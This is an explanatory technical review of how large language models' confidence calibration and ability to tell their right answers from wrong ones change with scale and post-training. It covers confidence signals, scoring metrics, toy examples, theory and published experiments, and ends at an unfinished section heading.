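# How calibration and error discrimination change with model scale and capability

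## Calibration, error discrimination and the ways a model shows confidence

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing at each step a probability for every possible next token. Its wrong answers read about as fluently as its right ones. Researchers therefore look for a number, called the model's confidence, that tracks how likely each answer is to be correct.

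Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is correct, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination means that its confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones, whatever the absolute level. Both are loosely called self-knowledge, but a model can have either without the other, and the difference matters most when models are improving. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish encoding more facts from getting better at telling known facts from unknown ones. They argue that most gains on factual questions have come from encoding more facts. Claims like this need careful testing because there are several kinds of confidence and several ways to score them, and these often give conflicting results.

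### Four confidence signals

Token probability lies closest to the machinery. On a multiple-choice question it is simply the probability that the model's output layer puts on the letter of the chosen option. A longer answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ has the probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65 for the whole sequence and 0.87 after that correction. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, this is the only signal that exists by construction; someone has to elicit or interpret the others. Its weakness shows on free text. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George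 Washington", and a low number then reflects uncertainty about wording, not about the fact.

P(True) gets around this by turning any answer into a true-or-false question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigned to (A). In a variant, the prompt also listed several other answers the model had produced to the same question.

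Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a number that the model writes out. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for an option from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, with 100 defined in the prompt as certainty and 25 as a pure guess. Most work on commercial models relies on stated confidence because it needs no access to the model's internals. But the number is generated text, so it need not match the model's underlying probabilities. A commenter on dynomight's blog post *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text accurately should reproduce the numbers people write, which are not especially well calibrated.

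The last signal, sample agreement, comes from asking the same question repeatedly with random sampling. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and it measures how stable the answer is, though a stable answer can still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, agreement is perfect, and researchers call the mistake a self-consistent error.

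Models also hedge in words and sometimes abstain, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know" when an answer was possible. Readers of a chatbot's reply see these cues and any confidence score the model states, but not the token probabilities.

Whether a model appears overconfident can depend on which confidence signal is used, so a finding of overconfidence is incomplete without specifying the signal. On one ten-option exam, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability for the same answers.

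### Scoring calibration and discrimination

Every standard metric uses only two values for each answer: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and a mark $z_i$ that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

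Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. An ECE of zero is perfect. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so some researchers also report the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten bins of equal width. The same data can give different values under the two rules, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

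The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected score only by reporting the true probability. It also splits into parts. Group the answers by their exact confidence value $c_k$, with $n_k$ answers and accuracy $a_k$ in group $k$, and write $a$ for overall accuracy. Then

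$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

The calibration term is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution grows when the groups differ in accuracy, so that a user can learn something about an answer from its confidence. Uncertainty, which dynomight describes as roughly how hard the questions are, depends here only on accuracy. It is highest at 50% accuracy and falls on either side. This term complicates comparisons across model sizes. Kadavath and colleagues warned that their small models earned good Brier scores on a programming test because nearly every program they wrote failed, which made the failures easy to predict.

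AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination and ignores calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-}).$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it suits signals whose values can't be trusted as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for this reason, since stated confidence is often too high or too low and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

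*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) points out that the evidence a model uses to choose an answer also limits how well it can judge that answer. A model that gets better at the task may therefore gain AUROC without getting better at using that evidence to judge itself. The paper recommends a measure from psychology, meta-d′, divided by how good the model actually is at the task. Meta-d′ is how good an ideal observer would have to be at the task to produce the observed confidence ratings. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) objects that meta-d′ assumes a choice between two options, which an open-ended question does not offer, and instead measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness. Most studies report plain AUROC, so a modest rise alongside a large gain in accuracy may not mean that the model has become better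 at judging its own answers.

### Three toy models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each get 70% of their answers right.

The flat model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, each with 70% confidence. All ten fall in one bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so ECE is zero. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence scores don't help a user find the three wrong answers.

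The ranking model also gives seven right answers and three wrong ones, but it assigns 100% confidence to the right ones and 99% to the wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean use this pattern to illustrate the same point. The right answer gets the higher confidence in all 21 pairings, so the AUROC is 1. The model is still very overconfident, with average confidence of 99.7% against 70% accuracy and an ECE of 0.30.

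The two-level model gives twenty answers. It assigns 90% confidence to ten of them, of which nine are right, and 50% to the other ten, of which five are right. Calibration is perfect again, but the confidence now provides some information about which answers are right. Of the 84 pairings, 45 are wins, 34 are ties and 5 are losses, so AUROC is (45 + 17)/84, or 0.74.

| Toy model (70% accuracy) | ECE | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | AUROC |
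|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-level | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Ranking | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1 |

The two-level model is the realistic one. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual question answering and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85.

The flat model scores better than the ranking model on both ECE and the Brier score, even though only the ranking model's confidence helps to find mistakes. An engineer with a set of marked answers can easily fix the ranking model by relabelling 99% as 0%, which makes it perfect on every metric. Relabelling cannot make the flat model separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives every answer the same confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports less extreme versions of the ranking model, with strong discrimination and high ECE, in several model families.

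Calibration and discrimination are not fully independent, though. A perfectly calibrated model (zero ECE) must have an AUROC above 0.5 unless it gives every answer the same confidence, because its higher-confidence answers are right more often.

### The always-90% model

This is the extreme form of a common pattern. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence on over 90% of questions, whether their answers are right or wrong. Larger models use a little more of the scale. When Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a number from 0 to 100, three values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. The remaining variation still carried information, so none of the six was truly flat.

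Now take a model that attaches 90% to everything, and let it get better at answering questions.

| Accuracy of the always-90% model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors per 100 answers | Share of errors at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 40 | 100% |
| 85% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 15 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 100% |

As accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.05, even though the model's confidence stays at 90%. A chart of ECE against model size would show a large improvement in calibration. The improvement is real in one sense, because a user who takes the 90% at face value is less misled, but it comes entirely from accuracy moving closer to a fixed confidence. At 95% accuracy, the model would be underconfident and ECE would again be 0.05. The Brier score also falls between 60% and 85% accuracy, partly through the calibration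 term and partly because the uncertainty term shrinks from 0.24 to 0.13. Resolution is zero throughout because the model gives every answer the same confidence, which therefore can't help a user tell errors from correct answers.

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model with 80% accuracy that says "yes" whenever it is asked if it knows the answer. The model would appear to be 80% accurate about what it knows.

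ECE can also fall because confidence moves towards accuracy. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a model's raw output scores by a constant, which flattens its probabilities. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), such methods lowered confidence on all questions alike, which reduced ECE but left AUROC poor. Training can have a similar effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's ECE fell during training that rewarded accurate confidence, but its AUROC did not rise. A drop in ECE is therefore weak evidence of better self-knowledge unless a measure of discrimination also improves.

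### Confidence in an answer and confidence on a question

Random sampling adds an ambiguity that older classifiers did not have. A model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so the probability that a particular answer is right can differ from the probability that the model gets the question right.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the matching properties response calibration and capability calibration. Response calibration compares confidence with the mark $z$ of one sampled answer. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, $\mu$, the fraction of correct answers over endless repeated samples. In practice they estimated $\mu$ from 100 samples per question. Suppose a confidence $s$ belongs to the question and stays the same whichever answer comes out. Its expected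 squared error on a single answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-z)^2\bigr]=(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu).$$

The first term on the right is the capability error, and the second is the variance from sampling. Averaging over questions gives their theorem that the two Brier scores differ by the variance of correctness. If a model gets a question right in 70 of 100 samples, a confidence of 0.7 has zero capability error but still averages a Brier score of 0.21 on single answers. The perfect confidence for a single answer would be 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

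If the flat model's ten answers were ten samples on one question with $\mu=0.7$, its constant 70% confidence would be exactly the right forecast of its ability on that question, but it would not help in choosing among the ten answers.

Token probability and P(True), in their usual forms, measure confidence in a particular answer, while sample agreement measures confidence on the question as a whole. Stated confidence can measure either, depending on whether the prompt asks for it before or after the model has answered. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to output P(IK), the probability of "I know", using the fraction of correct answers among 30 samples as the target, so P(IK) is a question-level measure. A model may achieve a high AUROC over a mixed set of questions mostly by recognising which questions are hard. This is useful for deciding when to call in a stronger model or a person,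 but it does not show that the model can detect its own error on a question it usually gets right.

### Scale, capability and post-training

Scale, capability and post-training can each affect a model's confidence, and not necessarily in the same direction, but people conflate them when they talk about "better models". Scale is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the amount of text and computation used in training. Capability is how much a model gets right on the tasks in question, whatever the cause. Post-training is everything developers do after the initial training to predict text. It includes instruction tuning on example requests and replies, preference training towards replies that human raters like, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and distillation from another model's outputs. A base model is one that has had no post-training.

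A good design varies one of these and holds the others constant. Kadavath and colleagues compared base models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, using the same training setup and the same 850 billion tokens of text, so that differences in confidence could be attributed to size. Cacioli included both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which keeps size fixed and varies post-training. Capability can also change while scale and training stay fixed, as when Confidence Bench tested the same underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-5, at three settings of reasoning effort.

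Comparisons of released products are rarely this controlled. GPT-5 Mini and Nano, in the same benchmark, are separate and smaller models, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite may differ in size, training text, post-training and distillation all at once. If the larger product has the better Brier score, any of these differences could be the reason, and so could its higher accuracy, through the score's uncertainty term. Researchers also usually measure confidence by token probability in base models and by stated confidence in commercial ones, so comparing an old base model with a new chatbot often means comparing two different measures. Developers could resolve some of this internally, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families.

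A third measure, alongside ECE and AUROC, is the share of errors made at high confidence, meaning the fraction of wrong answers with confidence above some threshold such as 90%. A developer could reduce this share by lowering every confidence score, so it should be read together with AUROC. The share can also rise while a model stays perfectly calibrated, because as more of its answers move into the 90% group, a larger share of its remaining errors comes from that group. If self-knowledge keeps pace with capability, discrimination should hold steady or improve, and the remaining errors should not become more concentrated at high confidence. A falling ECE alone would not show this, since the always-90% model could have one too. For each kind of evidence, the question is therefore whether ECE, AUROC and the share of errors made at high confidence rise, fall or stay flat as accuracy rises.

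## What theory predicts about scale and post-training

Developers train a base model to predict text, and penalise it at each token by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Calibration is a plausible by-product of this training, though not its explicit goal, and later training on rewards can easily damage it. We can infer much less about discrimination from the same mathematics.

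### Why predicting text tends to produce calibration

Log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% on a large set of questions where the answer is yes 60% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.696. Changing every 70% to 60% lowers the loss to 0.673, the minimum for any single probability. Relabelling the outputs in this way can always lower a miscalibrated model's loss. If the model is flexible enough to learn the relabelling itself, it has not yet reached the lowest loss it could.

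Training on log loss does not always produce a calibrated model. The true probabilities have the lowest possible loss and are calibrated, but a real model can only reach the lowest-loss predictor in its own limited family, which may not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability along an S-shaped curve. One class of points is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3, so the true probability of the second class jumps from 0 to 50% at −1 and from 50% to 100% at 1. The S-curve with the lowest loss cannot follow these jumps and is badly miscalibrated, even though the same family contains a perfectly calibrated predictor that gives 50% to every point.

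They replace "lowest possible loss" with a weaker condition. Take a finished predictor $f$ and relabel its outputs with some reasonably smooth function, so that every 70% becomes 60%, every 90% becomes 85%, and so on. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the most that any such relabelling could take off the loss. The smooth calibration error, smCE, is a relative of ECE that does without bins. For squared loss,

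$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\;\le\;\mathrm{pGap}(f)\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

A predictor that always reports 70% when the event happens 60% of the time has an smCE of 0.1. Relabelling 70% as 60% lowers its squared loss from 0.25 to 0.24, a drop of 0.01, or 0.1 squared. The square weakens the guarantee, because a model can be within 0.01 of its best relabelled loss and still be 10 percentage points off. A similar bound holds for log loss if the relabelling acts on log-odds.

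Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that large neural networks have a small gap, which the theorem itself does not establish. A few extra layers could carry out a simple relabelling, so if one would noticeably reduce the loss, further training should already have produced it. This argument depends on the loss on new data. Older image classifiers made many passes over small datasets, which drove down their training loss without a matching drop on new images, and they were often badly calibrated. Many language models see their training text about once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text.

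Relabelling changes all answers given with the same confidence in the same way. The flat model, which is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer, therefore passes the test with a gap of zero. Log loss rewards discrimination, since a model that separates likely answers from unlikely ones predicts better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained model has any minimum amount of it.

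### From tokens to meanings

A language model can phrase one answer in many ways, and no step of its training adds up the probability of every string that means "Paris", so calibration over tokens does not obviously carry over to answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) study when it does. They sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. They treat the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples, a form of sample agreement, as the confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, among questions where the largest group has 70% of the samples, that answer is right 70% of the time.

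Their argument extends the one about relabelling. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its top meaning has 70%, then scaling down every string with that meaning would lower the log loss. Such a change, called an exponential tilt, has the form

$$p'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,e^{w(x,y)},$$

where $w$ is some fixed amount for strings in the top meaning, depending only on the confidence, and zero for all others. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no tilt of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume, without full proof, that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. To learn this one, the model has to adjust its very first token according to where the whole answer is heading, so it needs an internal estimate of its own likely answers before it starts writing. It does not need to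 know which answer is correct.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It offers no guarantee after reward-based training, which no longer optimizes log loss, or for step-by-step reasoning, where the model often cannot predict its final answer in advance. Only the prediction about base models could be proved wrong, because any result is compatible with the lack of a guarantee.

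Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Base models answering in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in almost every case, including those under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually by overconfidence. The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were both trained with log loss, and both were better calibrated than a version that was fine-tuned and then put through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training.

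Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on the maths problems, making models underconfident in some cases and overconfident in others. Base models became underconfident because their most common final answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. Instruction-tuned models were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. To test the mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted this well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

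They also compared calibration with accuracy, their stand-in for scale. The two were not correlated among the base models that answered directly. Among overconfident configurations, there was little correlation beyond the always-90% effect, since an overconfident model's calibration error can be at most one minus its accuracy. But Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, so the lack of correlation may be specific to sample agreement.

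All of these predictions are about calibration to text, so if people often write a falsehood, a good text predictor will reproduce it with high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory not to cover TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, because its questions are unlike ordinary training text.

### Rare facts and long texts

More training data should still reduce errors, and theory gives some idea of how fast. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should invent birthdays at least about 20% of the time. This result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and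 Vempala, 2023) to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know".

The same share appears in a toy model of long-form writing. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study whether the uncertainty in a model's own generated text matches its log loss on human text. They assume that a model's output goes wrong whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token has frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token after $m$ training tokens shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. Human text has $\alpha$ close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. Ten times the data reduces this chance by only about a fifth at $\alpha=1.1$, and by about half at $\alpha=1.5$, the value they found for code. Their measurements on real models roughly agree. If facts follow a similar distribution, which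 neither paper establishes, errors such as invented birthdays should also decline slowly.

Errors of this kind are relatively easy to flag. A calibrated model that has no information about a birthday spreads its probability over 365 dates, so its guesses differ from one sample to the next. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates.

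### What reward training does to the probabilities

In one standard form of reward training, a developer gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$. Training then looks for a model $\pi$ with a high average reward that stays close to the starting model $\pi_0$, taken here to be the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

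KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Real training only approximates it.

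This is another exponential tilt, with $r/\beta$ in place of $w$. If the earlier argument is right, pretraining leaves no simple tilt that would improve calibration. Reward training adds a tilt to raise reward rather than to improve calibration, so its effect on confidence depends on what the reward tracks.

Suppose first that the reward follows the base model's own log-probability, so that answers it already finds likely also score well: $r=c\log\pi_0$. Then $\pi^*\propto\pi_0^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma=1+c/\beta$. At $\gamma=2.5$, a 70/30 split becomes

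$$\frac{0.7^{2.5}}{0.7^{2.5}+0.3^{2.5}}\approx 0.89,$$

or about 89/11. If the answer is still right 70% of the time, the model is now overconfident by 19 points, and its log loss has risen from 0.61 to 0.75. The same change takes 60% to 73% and 80% to 97%. On two-option questions the order of the confidences never changes, so AUROC stays exactly where it was, and dividing the log-probabilities by 2.5 restores the original numbers, which is the idea behind repairing preference-trained models with temperature scaling.

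With more than two options, sharpening can change how questions rank by top confidence, even though the most likely answer to each question stays the same. For example, one four-option question might have a 50/50/0/0 split and another might have 45% on one option and about 18% on each of the rest. After the same sharpening, the first question's top confidence is still 50%, while the second's has risen from 45% to 76%. Temperature scaling can undo this, but anyone using the sharpened confidences directly gets a different ranking.

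Rewards unrelated to correctness can do more damage. Suppose a calibrated model gives option A 80% on one question, and raters' preference for the wording of option B adds $2\beta$ to B's reward. The odds on A fall from 4 to $4/e^2$, or 0.54, so the model now chooses B with 65% confidence, although B is right only 20% of the time. On another question the reward is neutral, and the model keeps its 60% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. The answer less likely to be right now has the higher confidence, and no single temperature can reverse that order.

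Such rewards are plausible because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings, pick up the raters' preference for confident and fluent answers. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor calibration of aligned models to preference collapse. After training on pairs of answers, a model favours the preferred kind more heavily than people do, and on multiple-choice questions it concentrates probability on one option whether or not that option is right. In the formula, a small $\beta$ has much the same effect, because it magnifies every difference in reward.

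Xiao and colleagues also argue that a model cannot be perfectly calibrated above a critical accuracy. They define that accuracy as the highest a model can reach with zero ECE, so the claim is true by definition and does not show that more capable models must be overconfident. Relabeling the confidence in the chosen answer can remove its ECE without changing the answer.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

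A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities. Suppose the available evidence makes one answer 60% likely and another 40% likely. Under log loss, the model does best by assigning them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Under right-or-wrong grading with no KL penalty, it does best by giving the first answer every time. Its samples then all agree on an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

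Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to abstention. If "I don't know" scores 0, like a wrong answer, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that even a random guess has some chance of being right on multiple-choice questions, while on open questions the model needs some information to have that chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

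Their remedy is to announce a confidence target $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

The proof requires only the grading rule and a test-taker that maximises its expected score. For the result to apply to real models, developers must also select or train models on such scores, training must come close to the best policy, and the tendency to guess must carry over to ordinary use. There is some support for this in *KARL* (2026), where reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward on factual questions raised accuracy and eliminated abstention.

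However, changing the reward does not reliably produce the policy that maximizes expected reward. *KARL* also tried a fixed reward for abstaining, set between those for wrong and right answers. The best policy under such a reward is to abstain only when confidence is low, but the models often learned to abstain on everything. Training compared groups of sampled responses to the same question, and early on many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions scored highest. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded an expression of uncertainty on short factual questions as highly as a correct answer, so no policy could score better on them than constant abstention. Yet the trained model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on only 55% of questions in one test and 28% in another, and lost less than 15% of its accuracy in relative terms. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning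 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate abstention rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

So the incentive is real, but it poorly predicts how much a particular model will abstain. The incentive argument is also about how a model acts on its uncertainty, so a model that guesses on every question may still have token probabilities that separate its correct guesses from its wrong ones.

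### Which errors disappear first

None of these results implies that discrimination must rise with accuracy. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions with only two confidence levels, 98% and 50%, and be perfectly calibrated at both. As the model grows, it learns the answers to some questions in the 50% group, and these move to the 98% group.

| Questions at 98% / at 50% | Accuracy | Errors | Errors at 98% confidence | Share of errors at 98% | AUROC |
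|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 74% | 260 | 10 | 4% | 0.81 |
| 900 / 100 | 93% | 68 | 18 | 26% | 0.84 |
| 950 / 50 | 96% | 44 | 19 | 43% | 0.77 |

ECE is zero in every row. Total errors fall by more than 80%, while confident errors nearly double. AUROC first rises, then falls below its starting value.

This could happen if scaling mainly fills gaps in knowledge of rare facts, where a smaller model's guesses are scattered and easy to flag, and leaves widely repeated misconceptions in place. But if accuracy in the confident group also rose, from 98% to 99.8%, and its confidence rose to match, the last row would have about 27 errors, only two of them confident. The theorems allow either outcome because calibration does not determine which questions a model learns to answer as it grows.

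## Pretrained models compared across sizes

Comparing base models that differ mainly in size shows most directly how scale affects confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that larger residual networks, a common type of image classifier, were worse calibrated than smaller ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that later architectures did not follow this pattern. For language models, most of the evidence suggests that calibration improves with size, at least on short answers. There is less evidence on discrimination, and much of it comes from Kadavath and colleagues.

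### Lettered multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues had four base models, of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, choose between options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and used token probability as the confidence. On BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, ECE fell with size in almost all cases. The largest models were also well calibrated on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and even on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. Larger models can do worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, but Kadavath and colleagues did not see this when the prompt listed the options.

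These results depend heavily on the format. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the chosen option in full, and better when the prompt included five solved examples. It became much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Accuracy also fell sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely. Twenty solved examples did not fix this. A model can divide probability among concrete options just by comparing them with one another, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is correct.

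A true-or-false version of the questions tests that judgement more directly. The model saw either the right answer or a random wrong one and had to judge whether it was right. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. This overconfidence has little effect on average ECE if few answers fall there, but users are most likely to rely on a model when its confidence is near the extremes.

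Kadavath and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-bench tasks. If the fall in ECE were the always-90% effect, with accuracy simply rising towards a fixed confidence, tasks with higher accuracy should generally have had lower ECE. The result suggests that the models' confidence varied with the difficulty of the task, but the evidence is indirect because it compares tasks, not model sizes.

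### Judging their own answers

Discrimination is easier to study on open-ended tasks, where a model first writes an answer and then assigns it a P(True). Kadavath and colleagues tested models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), passages with a missing last word (LAMBADA), arithmetic, grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval). Larger models were generally better at telling their own right answers from wrong ones.

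Without solved examples from the same task, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) clearly separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. For instance, nearly all its arithmetic answers had a P(True) above 0.5. Adding examples mostly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with programs and worked maths solutions.

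Kadavath and colleagues also compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on answers that had a P(True) above 0.5. The gap widened as models grew, which they took as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. But the gap depends on accuracy as well as discrimination. Suppose a model always accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If 5% of all its answers are right, 12% of the accepted ones are, a gap of 7 points. If 30% of all its answers are right, 53% of the accepted ones are, a gap of 23 points. The gap has tripled even though the model is no better at telling right from wrong. At 90% accuracy, it would shrink to 6 points. AUROC is better evidence because accuracy does not mechanically change it.

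In another experiment, models of each size judged answers written by models of every other size. Larger judges had higher AUROCs, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the size of the judge. These two effects oppose each other when a model judges its own answers, because a larger model is a better judge but its answers are harder to judge. Between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters, the first effect was stronger.

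Small models' answers are easier to judge for at least two possible reasons. Their mistakes may be cruder. The models may also be right only on easy questions, so a judge that recognises easy questions will do well without examining the answers. The experiment does not separate these explanations. In either case, a judge that stays the same size will have more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when they come from larger models.

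Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment, *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. They trained models of increasing size from scratch on a structured collection of facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the correct answer appeared word for word in the training data. For a fixed dataset, larger models and those trained for longer hallucinated less, but the hallucinations of larger models were harder to detect. Larger detectors did better on any given model's output. These detectors were separate from the models' ordinary answer probabilities, so the result does not directly measure the models' own confidence.

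A confidence signal can also become less useful as models grow. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers to each question and measured their entropy, which is high when the answers vary widely. Low entropy should indicate that a model knows the answer, but on HumanEval the AUROC of this signal fell with model size. The larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different working programs, so high entropy no longer meant that they were failing.

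### Predicting which questions a model can answer

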